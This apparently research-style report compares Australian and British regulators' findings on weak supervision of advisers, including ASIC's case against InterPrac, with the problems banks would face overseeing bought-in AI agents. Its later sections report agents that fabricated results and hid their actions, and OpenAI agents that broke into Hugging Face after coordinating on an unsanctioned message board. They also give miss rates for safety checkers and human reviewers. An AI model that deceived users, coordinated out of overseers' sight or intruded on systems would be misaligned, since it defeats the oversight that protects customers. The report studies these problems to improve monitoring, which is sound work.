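InterPrac has authorised advisers under its licence since 2004 and receives fees from them. It resembles what the British call a host. ASIC's case is about two groups of InterPrac's representatives: Ferras Merhi and his firm Venture Egg, and Rhys Reilly and his company. They advised people to move their superannuation (retirement savings) into the Shield Master Fund and the First Guardian Master Fund.

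Between 2021 and 2024, about 6,843 clients invested about $677 million in the two funds on this advice, according to ASIC's *Concise Statement* (2025). The average was nearly $99,000 per client. Merhi and Venture Egg's clients accounted for about $416 million and Reilly's for about $262 million. Both funds have since collapsed, and liquidators are winding them up. Most investors have been unable to withdraw their money since early 2024.

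ASIC alleges that no competent adviser could have recommended either fund. Both lacked a significant track record, charged high fees and put money into opaque underlying investments. InterPrac let its advisers recommend a fund if an outside research firm had given it a high enough rating. First Guardian had 3.5 stars from SQM Research, which meant "acceptable" but "low investment grade". ASIC alleges that InterPrac made no assessment of its own, and that nobody there considered either fund's disclosure document until July 2023.

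InterPrac allegedly had many warnings about the advisers. In 2021 a marketing company that found clients for Venture Egg proposed promoting Shield with a chart of the fund's performance since 2016, although the fund was only registered in 2021. InterPrac did not approve the plan as proposed. In June 2022 it noticed a sudden rise in new business and audited Venture Egg. The auditors found that the advice was "cookie cutter", a phrase ASIC (2019) had also used about Doyle's advice, and that clients were generally offered a standard portfolio that included Shield.

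InterPrac then ordered Venture Egg to submit all its advice for approval, as RI had done with Doyle. In the next six weeks, Venture Egg's advisers recommended Shield to 75 clients but sent InterPrac only three advice documents. ASIC alleges that InterPrac realised Venture Egg was ignoring the order and did nothing more to enforce it.

For most of the period, InterPrac let representatives choose which files it would audit. In May 2023 it reviewed ten files, five of which contained advice to put all of the client's superannuation into Shield. The reviewers criticised the advice on other grounds but did not consider whether Shield was suitable. By then, InterPrac's head of compliance was also doing paid consulting work for one of Merhi's companies.

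In July 2023, after ASIC raised concerns, InterPrac told advisers to stop putting new money into the funds. Its managing director, Garry Crole, allegedly told compliance managers that the funds were "heavily conflicted". But InterPrac did not monitor whether advisers obeyed. During July and August, about 1,389 clients put $67.3 million into First Guardian, and from July onwards about 2,358 put $75.6 million into Shield. In September InterPrac lifted the ban on First Guardian at Merhi's request.

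In June 2024 Merhi told InterPrac that his companies had received more than $19 million from businesses associated with First Guardian. InterPrac kept him as a representative for almost another year.

### InterPrac's defence

InterPrac said it would defend the case "vigorously", according to Professional Planner's *InterPrac denies wrongdoing as ASIC sues over Shield, First Guardian involvement* (2025). Crole, who also ran InterPrac's parent company, Sequoia, blamed an "external investment product failure", according to ifa's *ASX grills Sequoia over ASIC lawsuit disclosure*.

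Others seem to share the blame. Macquarie and Netwealth, two companies that let people invest their superannuation in the funds, admitted breaking the law and agreed to repay what their members had put in. The investors' guide *What is being done?* reports 18 court cases by ASIC against 35 people and companies as of October 2026. SQM is among those ASIC is suing. But these failures would not explain why InterPrac, if the allegations are true, did not enforce its own orders to Venture Egg.

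InterPrac has used similar arguments against its clients' claims. The Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA), which settles disputes as the ombudsman does in Britain, found that advice to invest in Shield had left one client $423,534.94 worse off. InterPrac said it would pay, according to Professional Planner's *InterPrac ignored warnings in Shield PDS* (2026). But in March 2026 it sued AFCA, partly because AFCA cannot assign blame to the funds. By May InterPrac was delaying payments, as Professional Planner's *InterPrac delays paying out Shield, First Guardian investors amid AFCA dispute* (2026) reports.

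InterPrac also brought an investor, Melinda Kee, into the lawsuit. According to Super Review's *InterPrac pulls First Guardian victim into AFCA lawsuit*, InterPrac argues that she has not yet suffered a definite loss, because First Guardian's liquidator is still recovering assets, and that SQM is partly to blame. Arkinstall's (2026) *InterPrac v AFCA court case puts complaints payments on hold* reports that AFCA has stopped issuing formal decisions about InterPrac until the lawsuit is over. The court was expected to hear the case in October 2026 but appears not to have ruled by early December.

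Clients who win their complaints may still have trouble collecting compensation. In March 2026 Sequoia agreed to sell InterPrac for $50,000, less than an eighth of the loss AFCA had found for one client. InterPrac faced about 911 open complaints over the two funds, according to ASIC (2026), and the sale might have ended Sequoia's guarantee of InterPrac's debts. ASIC asked the court to appoint a receiver to investigate. Sequoia cancelled the sale in May, and ASIC dropped the case in July after the companies gave undertakings about the guarantee. Professional Planner's *Sequoia sells down Centrepoint stake as cash-raising plan takes shape* (2026) reports that Sequoia was looking for another buyer by September.

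That month ASIC banned Crole from senior roles in financial services businesses for ten years. It found that he had known of serious concerns about the advisers and had not responded adequately. The ban is ASIC's decision, not a court's finding against InterPrac, and Crole can ask a tribunal to review it. The next procedural hearing in ASIC's case against InterPrac is on 9 April 2027.

### Which failures appear in both countries

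Firms in both Britain and Australia failed to act on what they knew. One British firm in the 2016 insurance review ignored an insurer's audit of its representative. In Australia, RI had files of Doyle's that had failed review, and InterPrac allegedly had more than a year of audits with poor results.

Some firms also let representatives supply the evidence used to supervise them. Alsford accepted a representative's perfect call-monitoring figures, and InterPrac allegedly let advisers choose which files would be audited.

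Income from representatives is a plausible motive in both countries, but the Australian evidence for it is weaker. Some British firms admitted they could not afford to supervise all their representatives properly. ASIC pointed out that RI kept Doyle's clients by keeping Doyle, but it did not have to prove a motive to show that RI had broken section 961L.

The two countries differ more in how much information the firms had. The British firms surveyed in 2016 visited at most about 9% of their representatives' sites in a year, so many probably knew little about what happened there. RI had a bank's vetting team and regular figures on new business. It also read Doyle's files before appointing him, which went further than the tick-box checks the FCA criticised. If ASIC's account is right, RI found the weaknesses and appointed him anyway. InterPrac's alleged reliance on star ratings is closer to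 the British pattern, although it was checking funds rather than representatives.

Limits on what a representative may do had opposite effects in the UK and Australia. Kession escaped liability to investors under section 39 because its representative had ignored a ban on dealing with retail clients. When Doyle ignored RI's product rules, the breach counted against RI because it should have noticed. But the Kession investors were seeking compensation, while ASIC was enforcing RI's duty to supervise.

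The Australian cases did not involve vague contracts or representatives shared between several firms, both of which the FCA found in insurance. Australian firms may still have these problems. The FCA examined the whole relationship at each firm, whereas ASIC sued over particular failures, so other problems might not appear in its cases.

### The arrangement or the rules

RI ignored warnings under a different statute and regulator from the British firms, and in a different line of business. British law, which let any authorised firm appoint representatives, therefore cannot alone explain the failures in both countries. A more likely cause is something the two systems share, such as the fact that a firm earns money from outside businesses and has to pay to supervise them.

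This conclusion rests on only two firms, and both attracted attention because things had gone badly wrong. A public inquiry into Australian finance had already used RI and Doyle as a case study of bad advice, according to ASIC (2022).

Firms may also supervise their own employees badly. Testing whether using representatives makes the problem worse would require comparing them with employed advisers who sell the same products under the same law. Neither the Australian cases nor the FCA's complaints figures provide that comparison.

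## What regulators have found about firms that use AI from outside suppliers

Regulators have begun to examine how financial firms use AI, including AI they buy, but so far they have mostly surveyed firms and collected examples. They have published nothing as detailed as the 2016 insurance review, in which FCA staff listened to sales calls and found forged signatures. Much of what they have written about AI agents sets out what firms should do, which is not evidence that firms are failing to do it.

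### How much AI firms buy

The best British figures come from a survey that the Bank of England and the FCA have run four times. They published the latest results, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October. DIGIT's *How autonomous are AI agents in UK finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms took part, including banks, insurers and investment firms, and that 105 of them completed a longer version with detailed questions about AI agents.

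Of the firms that responded, 86% were using AI. Outside companies supplied 39% of the AI systems they reported, up from 33% in 2024. For systems that the firms classed as highly material, the outside share was 53%, up from 35%. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) also reports the 53% figure. Firms now seem to buy their most important systems more often than the rest, whereas in 2024 they bought both about equally often.

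Some of the increase may come from a change in who answered. The regulators cautioned that differences in respondents and scope limit comparisons between surveys.

The survey also found that the three largest providers accounted for 79% of firms' cloud and computing relationships. A principal firm often has dozens of small representatives and can usually manage without any one of them, but a bank that depends on one of these three providers is more like the insurance brokers that could not discipline a large retailer. The 79% figure covers only cloud and computing services, and the market for AI agents may be less concentrated.

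### What firms let AI agents do

Among the 105 firms that completed the longer survey, 80% had deployed AI agents and another 14% planned to within a year. Most used them cautiously:

| What the agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions made by people | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with some autonomy, but need human approval for certain actions | 22% |
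| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

A firm can appear in several rows. The last row amounts to about two firms.

The most common agents helped staff with office work or wrote code. Only 16% of firms (about 17) used agents to communicate automatically with customers, rising to 34% with planned uses included. No more than 9% expected to have agents making trades, starting payments or approving outcomes for customers within the next year.

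The closest equivalent to a car dealer selling insurance is a bought-in AI agent that deals with customers by itself. Such agents are still uncommon in British finance, so few firms have had to supervise one. The absence of a scandal is therefore weak evidence that firms are supervising them well. The 39% and 53% figures cover AI of every kind and do not show how many customer-facing agents came from suppliers.

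### Policies without monitoring

In the longer survey, 94% of firms had firm-wide policies, principles or standards on AI. But only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and similar shares reported leakage testing and periodic reviews of their systems.

These percentages imply that at least four in ten firms had a policy but did not report ongoing monitoring. Since 80% had deployed agents, at least three in ten were using agents without reporting ongoing monitoring.

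This is the closest any regulator has come to publishing a measure of thin monitoring for AI, but it is rough. Firms reported on their own practices, and some may monitor their riskier systems without counting that as ongoing monitoring. An agent that summarises documents for staff may also need much less monitoring than one that talks to customers. But the firms that did report monitoring may do it poorly. When the FCA checked principal firms in 2024, it judged fewer than half of the yearly reviews they had done to be good. The regulators described the AI survey as evidence about the firms that took part, not a comprehensive assessment.

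### The FCA's examples of good and poor practice

On 19 October, a week before the survey came out, the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a set of examples of good practice and areas for improvement. It updated the page on 1 December.

The FCA has long said that it will not write special rules for AI, and firms had struggled to work out how existing rules applied. Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended that the FCA publish practical guidance by the end of 2026. The law firm Latham & Watkins gives this background in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). The guidance covers governance and accountability, operational resilience (a firm's ability to keep its services running when something goes wrong), and the treatment of customers, especially vulnerable ones, under the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm.

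The FCA drew its examples from talks with the industry, its own supervision and its AI Lab, where firms try out AI with the regulator's support. Firms in the Lab chose to join, so they may be more careful than most, while supervisors may have spent more time on firms that already worried them. The examples therefore show what can happen but not how often it does.

*Data Quality for AI Governance* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the FCA found firms' governance of AI lagging behind their use of it, with weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring. The FCA's reviews of principal firms also describe these three problems. But the wording of the AI findings comes from a media alert sent to journalists, which may have put them more starkly than the FCA did.

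Some lawyers expect a crackdown in supervision and enforcement. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* refers to failings the FCA had detected at more than 200 companies. The FCA published good examples alongside poor ones, so that number may include every firm it drew on and should not be read as a count of badly run firms.

David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thought the examples did little to clarify what the FCA expects, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026). If he is right, firms that want to comply may still not know how much monitoring is enough. Principal firms had less excuse for not knowing their duties, which the FCA considered clear and longstanding.

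The FCA has warned of the risk of "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*). It also expects AI agents to have clear limits that protect consumers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*). The FCA has seen appointed representatives with vague contracts do more than their principal firms meant to allow, but these reports of its AI guidance do not describe an agent bought from a supplier doing the same.

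Better evidence may follow if the FCA examines firms' use of AI more closely, as Latham & Watkins expects. Latham & Watkins advises firms to be ready to prove that they meet the FCA's expectations. The FCA also intends to use AI agents in its own work. Latham & Watkins reports that a speech accompanying the guidance described the FCA as becoming an "agentic regulator". The speech appears to be Rusu (2026), *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*.

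### Seeing inside a supplier's AI

In April 2026 the FCA published findings from its 2025 work with about 140 firms on cyber threats and new technology. The FCA reported that firms found it a "challenge" to assess whether their suppliers' use of AI fitted their own approach to risk, according to MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026). The publication added no new requirements.

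Similarly, in the October survey, 34% of firms named limited transparency as a constraint on their use of AI from outside companies, and 40% named information security and operational resilience. Financial Institutions News reports that financial firms asked for clearer contracts with suppliers and a more transparent supply chain, especially for AI. They also wanted important suppliers to take part in rehearsals of their incident response.

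The problem extends beyond banks. In March 2026 the FCA highlighted that "buy-side" firms, which invest money for clients, rely heavily on outside providers (Ropes & Gray).

Principal firms could have visited their representatives' offices, read the customer files and listened to the calls, but often did not. The difficulty is different for a bank that uses a supplier's AI model, because it may ask how the supplier trained the model, or when the supplier last changed it, and get no useful answer.

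A bank can still choose not to buy an agent it cannot assess. Some insurance brokers in the 2016 review had appointed representatives whose business they did not understand, and a bank that bought an agent it did not understand would be making the same mistake. The bank would also have less excuse for ignoring what the agent told customers, because it could read that without the supplier's help.

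### Australia's review of 23 licence holders

In October 2024, two years before the FCA published its examples, ASIC published *Beware the gap*, a review of how 23 licence holders in banking, credit, insurance and financial advice governed their use of AI. The licence holders reported 624 uses in operation or under development in December 2023.

Outside companies had developed the models behind 30% of these uses. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reported a similar share for Britain the following year, with a third of uses coming from outside.

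ASIC found that many licence holders relied heavily on suppliers for their models, and not all had suitable arrangements for managing the risks. Nearly half had no policy on fairness to consumers or bias. One used a "black box" model to score credit risk and could not explain which facts about an applicant had affected the score.

ASIC's review provides the clearest finding by any regulator that financial firms were supervising suppliers' AI poorly. Unlike a survey, it includes the regulator's own judgement of the firms' arrangements. But ASIC was mainly concerned that governance would fall further behind as firms used more AI, and it did not show that the gaps had already caused widespread losses. Most of the systems helped staff make decisions rather than acting by themselves, so the review is best read as a baseline from before AI agents.

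Australia has since tightened its rules on suppliers in general. A standard called CPS 230, in force since July 2025, requires banks, insurers and superannuation trustees to manage the risks of depending on important service providers, but it does not cover financial advice businesses such as RI Advice. In December 2025 the Australian government decided to rely mainly on existing laws for AI rather than pass a separate act. So if ASIC took a licence holder to court over a supplier's AI agent, it would probably use general duties such as those in section 912A, which RI Advice breached by having poor computer security.

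### The Mills Review

In January 2026 the FCA asked Sheldon Mills to examine how AI might change retail financial services in the long term. Mills had criticised the harm linked to principal firms in 2021.

Mills's report, the FCA's *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services*, came out in July. He wrote that he wanted to explore "a range of plausible futures" and did not claim certainty about where AI was heading. The review therefore provides recommendations rather than evidence about how firms supervise AI now. It also leaves out wholesale markets, where Alsford and many of the firms in the 2019 investment review did business.

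Mills made seven recommendations. The FCA will leave the Consumer Duty and its rules on senior managers as they are, but will review within three to six months which activities need authorisation, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*. That puts the review between October 2026 and January 2027. Scottish Legal News' *FCA weighs AI regulation as review warns of risks to financial consumers* reports that the FCA is considering whether to oversee general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which people increasingly use for financial decisions.

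Tamara Raoufi, a lawyer quoted in TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*, thinks it becomes harder to decide who is responsible once AI acts on people's behalf.

### The firm stays responsible

On 24 November 2026 the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out what it expects of regulated firms, technology companies and social media platforms. A regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for following the rules, whether the firm built the AI or bought it (Albu, 2026, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*).

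Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) treats this as a reminder. Seven months earlier, WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026) had already described the FCA's view that senior managers remain accountable even when the firm outsources its systems.

A firm must be able to show that it understands how much autonomy its AI has and what risks this creates. It must also know what controls it needs to manage those risks in real time, including under stress. A yearly review like the one for appointed representatives would not be enough, because an AI agent could mislead thousands of customers between reviews.

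Firms should also prepare for customers who send their own AI agents. A bank would need to recognise when it was dealing with an agent and know what the customer had allowed the agent to do. It should also consider whether to accept payments ordered by an agent, and who would bear the loss if a payment went wrong.

### Suppliers that need their own authorisation

The FCA also told technology companies that some of them may need authorisation. Calling a business a technology provider does not remove the need, because Parliament decides which activities are regulated. Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*, explains that the risk arises when an agent goes from giving information to acting, for example by moving money or arranging a loan. But the provider of an agent that only talks may also need authorisation, because Albu's list of activities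 that may require it includes financial advice and financial promotions as well as payments and credit broking.

An AI supplier does not become exempt just because an authorised bank uses its product, whereas a car dealer acting as an appointed representative is exempt because a principal firm is responsible for its sales. If the supplier itself carries on a regulated activity, it needs its own permission or an exemption, and the bank remains responsible for its own business.

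Many suppliers will probably not need authorisation. A software company that sells a bank an agent to serve the bank's customers may not be doing any regulated business itself. The FCA's warning seems aimed mainly at companies that offer personal AI agents directly to consumers. However, the FCA expects some agents that are outside its rules at launch to come within them later as the products change.

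A supplier that did need permission might try to become the bank's appointed representative, which it can be because, unlike its software, it is a company. The bank would then take on a principal firm's duties towards the supplier. Section 39 would not cover everything, though, because some activities, such as payment services, come under separate regulations.

Authorising AI suppliers would let the FCA inspect them directly and rely less on each bank to do so. It would not necessarily make banks more careful, because a bank might assume that an authorised supplier needed little supervision, much as three wholesale brokers in the 2016 review underestimated their responsibility for representatives.

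### Guidance from the United States and Singapore

FINRA, which oversees American brokers, discussed AI agents in its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025. It warned that agents might act without human approval, exceed the authority their users intended, or make decisions in so many steps that firms could not easily trace how they were made. FINRA presented these as risks to consider, not as failures it had found at brokers. It suggested that brokers restrict what agents can access, record what agents do and decide where a person must be involved.

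The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025, after reviewing how some banks managed their AI models. The proposals apply to all financial institutions and cover AI agents. Boards and senior managers would be responsible for overseeing AI. Each institution would keep a list of its AI uses, assess how much it relied on each, and have controls for testing, monitoring and outside suppliers. These are also expectations, although the review gave the authority some direct knowledge of what banks were doing.

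### What regulators have seen and what they fear

Regulators have observed some failures with AI and only warned of others:

| Problem | Evidence from regulators |
|---|---|
| Gaps in monitoring | Reported among the FCA's findings in 2026. Only about half of surveyed firms reported ongoing monitoring. |
| Unclear accountability | Reported among the FCA's findings in 2026. |
| Weak control of suppliers' AI | Found by ASIC at some licence holders in 2024. Firms have also told the FCA that assessing suppliers is difficult. |
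| Relying too much on a supplier | A warning from the FCA. |
| Agents exceeding their authority | A warning from FINRA. The FCA expects firms to set clear limits. |
| Suppliers doing regulated business without authorisation | A warning from the FCA. |

The problems regulators have observed mostly involve AI in general, while their warnings are mostly about agents. No regulator appears to have published a case in which a supplier's AI agent mis-sold a financial product, or fined a firm for supervising such an agent badly. Nor does any appear to have found that a firm neglected its AI because supervising it would have cost the firm revenue. British firms admitted to the FCA that they had neglected their representatives for that reason.

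## Whether thin monitoring would recur with AI agents

The reviews of principal firms suggest four causes of thin monitoring: having too few skilled people, growing rapidly, using the same checks for every representative, and trusting IT systems and representatives' own declarations too much. A bank that uses AI agents could have all of these problems. It can keep a written record of every conversation, which most principal firms lacked, but the record may be too long for anyone to read.

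### Too few people who can spot a mistake

One firm in the 2016 insurance review had a single part-time employee overseeing 2,761 sellers. A bank that uses an AI agent doesn't need anyone to travel between branches to supervise it, and software can read much of the agent's output. But the bank still needs people who can recognize wrong answers.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers work with a coding agent that sometimes wrote code with a hidden mistake. The code passed the automatic checks, so a programmer could find the mistake only by reading the code, thinking about the requirements or devising further tests. The programmers resolved 28 of 71 such mistakes.

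Beginners resolved 17% and the most advanced programmers 57%, although one group had only six people and the other seven. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If the same is true in a bank, an employee who knows the insurance policy will be a better checker than one who knows the software.

People who can test the agent itself are also in short supply. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that researchers who evaluate the most advanced models are struggling with the pace of development and the cost of computing. A bank that wanted its own testers would probably have to hire from the same small group.

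### Growth without new staff

About half of the firms in the 2016 review had recently appointed representatives while admitting that they needed more resources to oversee their existing ones. Each appointment at least required a contract and an entry on the register. A bank can double an AI agent's work just by sending it more customers, without any similar step that might prompt someone to check whether supervision has kept up.

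Some agents can also create copies of themselves during a task. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can delegate to as many as a thousand copies in a single run, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Growth in numbers is therefore likely to be a bigger problem with AI agents than it was with representatives. Automatic monitoring can grow just as easily, but it is harder to expand the team that follows up its findings.

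### The same checks for every risk

Over half of the insurance firms could not show that they watched riskier representatives more closely. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports a similar result for AI agents. Among businesses that build on Anthropic's models, a person had some part in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on the most complex tasks.

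Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users who give agents more freedom. Complex tasks are not always risky, and Anthropic cannot see any checks its customers make later. Still, people were less involved in complex tasks, where mistakes are probably harder to see.

A bank could easily do better by having staff read every conversation about pensions and very few about branch opening hours. But many principal firms did not vary their monitoring, although they could have.

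### Trusting the agent's own account

Some insurance firms relied too heavily on IT systems to control their sellers. The programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues made a similar mistake. They knew the automatic checks covered only basic functions, but they often relied on generic checks of their own that could not reveal the fault. In 79% of the cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

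An agent's report on its own work is much like a representative's declaration. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company used a web-browsing agent for tasks that included ordering a pizza. One participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to the basket and believed this, although the basket contained only two.

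That was probably an innocent error, but agents sometimes mislead people deliberately. The Decoder reports that METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, documented 44 incidents in which agents at AI companies knowingly acted against their users' intentions. Some agents fabricated results or tried to hide what they had done. The companies had given METR their most capable internal models, so these incidents are weak evidence of how a bank's customer service agent would behave.

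A bank can avoid the problem by checking the agent's account against its own records. If the agent reports cancelling a payment, the bank's ledger will show whether it did. The better principal firms in the FCA's 2024 check similarly compared representatives' activity reports with their own data.

Presenting an agent's work more clearly may help less than a bank would hope. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement in accuracy.

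### Advantages over a principal firm

The bank's best advantage is that it can search its log. If a customer complains that the agent never mentioned an exclusion for private hire, the bank can find every other conversation about private hire in minutes and contact those customers. ITC had no recording of even the disputed sale.

But as at Alsford, a record helps only if someone examines it. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had transcripts of its agents' work but did not learn of the breach until a week later, according to Fortune (2026).

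Testing can be cheap too. Software can simulate thousands of customers overnight, whereas a mystery shopper may need a day to visit one dealer. This suits short conversations, such as questions about a savings rate. But *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reliable testing of agents that take many steps costs more than most deploying firms could justify. Nobody can list in advance everything a flexible agent might do. A bank could therefore test a rate-quoting agent much more thoroughly than one that handles a whole insurance claim.

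Finally, a bank can suspend an agent almost instantly. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents on the market, reports that users can pause or stop Claude Code at any time. One principal firm in the 2016 review could not dismiss its representatives without leaving their customers without service, because it lacked their records. A bank would have the records, but it would still need staff or another system to serve the customers. It would also have to notice the problem before it could stop the agent.

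### How many conversations a bank would have to read

If a hypothetical bank's AI agent held 50,000 conversations a day and made a serious error in 1 of every 1,000, it would mislead about 50 customers a day.

Suppose staff read 200 conversations chosen at random, and each has a 0.1% chance of containing an error. The chance that all 200 are error-free is 0.999^200, or about 82%, so staff have only about an 18% chance of reading one or more of the day's errors. They would have to read about 3,000 conversations to raise that chance to 95%.

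If reading a conversation takes five minutes and a working day is seven and a half hours, reading 200 conversations a day would take just over two people and reading 3,000 would take 33. If the bank instead kept reading 200 a day, it would take 15 days to reach 3,000, and in that time the agent would mislead about 750 customers.

These figures assume that readers recognise every error they see. If they recognised only 39%, the share of hidden mistakes the programmers resolved, the chance of finding an error among 200 conversations would fall to about 8%. The programmers' rate is only a rough guide to how bank staff would do, because comparing an answer with the terms of a policy might be easier than checking code.

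A bank looking for rare errors could read carefully every day and still miss them. Principal firms faced a much easier problem. Almost none of the Alsford sales calls that the FCA reviewed fully complied with its rules, so anyone who listened carefully to two or three would almost certainly have found something wrong. Alsford's staff heard many more than that, so a bigger sample would not have helped them much.

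Reading conversations at random is also an inefficient way to find rare errors. A bank would do better to focus on conversations that ended in a complaint, a cancellation or a large payment. But it should still read some at random, because a customer who never learns of a mistake will not complain.

### Five hundred alerts a day

The bank could have software read every conversation, but most of the alerts might be false. Suppose an automatic checker catches 90% of the errors and wrongly flags 1% of the sound conversations. It would catch 45 of the 50 errors and flag about 500 of the 49,950 sound conversations. The bank's staff would receive about 545 alerts, and only about one in 12 would point to a real error.

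Reviewing the alerts at five minutes each would take about six people. That is much better than having 33 people read 3,000 random conversations, which would contain about three errors on average. But these reviewers' time is now the scarce resource. If they wrongly dismissed half of the real alerts, the bank would deal with only 22 or 23 of the day's 50 errors, even though its software had checked every conversation.

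A company can set a checker to be more or less suspicious. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for a checker that blocks dangerous actions by its coding agent. A fast filter looks at each action first, and a slower stage then reconsiders whatever the filter flags. Applied to the imaginary bank, Anthropic's rates would give these results:

| Checker | False alerts a day | Errors caught | Errors missed |
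|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative checker | About 500 | 45 | 5 |
| Anthropic's fast filter alone | About 4,250 | About 47 | About 3 |
| Anthropic's full checker | About 200 | About 41 | About 9 |

The slower stage removes more than 4,000 false alerts but misses about six more errors. Anthropic measured the full checker's 17% miss rate on just 52 dangerous actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 10% and 30%. Bad financial advice may also be harder to spot than a dangerous command, because whether advice is bad can depend on the customer's circumstances.

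An agent can resolve some alerts without a person. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reports that its checker blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, but that only about 7% of chats interrupt the user. The agent often finds a safer way to proceed by itself. A bank could use this method before its agent sends an answer or makes a payment, but not after a customer has acted on bad advice.

Agents with nearly equal accuracy can also need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. A bank that compared suppliers only on accuracy could badly underestimate how many reviewers it would need.

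A more accurate agent would make follow-up more tedious. If the agent erred in only 1 of every 10,000 conversations, the checker in our example would still produce about 500 alerts a day, but only four or five would be real, so staff would dismiss more than a hundred false alerts for each real one.

### How attention fades

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a study of how repeated approval requests affect human review. Claude Code can ask its user to approve a command before running it. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, at some point in each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while an automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

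Anthropic was testing its own product, and used the results to justify making the checker the default. The testers also had little to lose in a test environment, so they may have been more careless than people at work. But the fall from 17% to 5% should worry a bank whose staff must each get through 90 alerts a day.

In ordinary use, people approved 97% of Claude Code's requests. Most requests were probably safe, so this figure alone does not prove carelessness. But when Claude Code presented a whole plan for approval, users rejected 39% of those plans. People may think harder about a few large decisions than about many small ones. If so, a bank could get more careful review by grouping similar alerts into one case.

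Anthropic's February study of experienced users is more encouraging. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of the agent's work). Anthropic thinks experienced users still supervise the agent, but step in when necessary instead of approving every action.

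The Decoder concluded, less favourably, that experienced users grant more freedom without intervening much more often. The data fit both readings, because Anthropic counted interruptions and did not measure how many errors people missed. About a third of the interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections. Others had nothing to do with errors, for example when the agent was slow. The study also covers only one supplier's agent, which people overwhelmingly use for software.

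The evidence is mixed on whether a bank could rely on an agent to ask for help when it was unsure. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask questions more often than users interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. *SWE-chat* (2026), which examined real users' sessions with coding agents, found the opposite. Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%. Users also objected to the agent's response after about 46% of their prompts, which means many were checking its work once they saw it.

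A visible failure can restore attention, but perhaps only briefly. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study caught 12 of 24 hidden mistakes that came immediately after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are small and some tasks were much harder than others, though the difference remained after adjustment for task difficulty.

In the same study, the programmers resolved 28% of hidden mistakes in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen their first results. Practice may explain part of the improvement. A bank could try to improve its staff's reviews in the same way, by planting known errors among the conversations they check and telling them afterwards which they missed.

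Most of this evidence comes from programmers, and much of it from experiments. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that research on overseeing AI is largely theory and controlled studies with artificial checking tasks. No study cited here measured how well bank staff check an agent's conversations with customers.

### One fault in every copy

If one car dealer forgets an exclusion or misleads customers, other dealers may still treat their customers properly. But every copy of an AI agent has the same model and instructions, so if one copy misunderstands an exclusion, the others probably do too. All 50 of the imaginary bank's daily errors could therefore have the same cause.

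Because every copy of the agent shares the same fault, the fault does more harm before the bank finds it but is easier to deal with afterwards. Once staff have found one wrong answer about private hire, they can search for similar answers and correct every copy at once. A principal firm that discovers mis-selling at one dealer still has to investigate the other dealers separately.

Shared faults also change what a 90% catch rate means. In the earlier example, the checker missed five of the 50 errors each day. Suppose instead that all 50 errors are of one kind, and the checker can detect nine out of ten kinds. It will probably catch all 50 on the first day, but there is a one in ten chance that it will catch none, and the agent will go on misleading 50 customers a day while the monitoring reports show nothing wrong.

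A software checker is more likely to miss an agent's errors if both use the same underlying model, because both may apply the policy wrongly in the same way. Using a different model should help, but the two models may still share some faults. This is another reason for people to read a random sample of the agent's work even when software checks all of it.

Agents can also go wrong together by influencing one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face after agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board.

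### Changes made by the supplier

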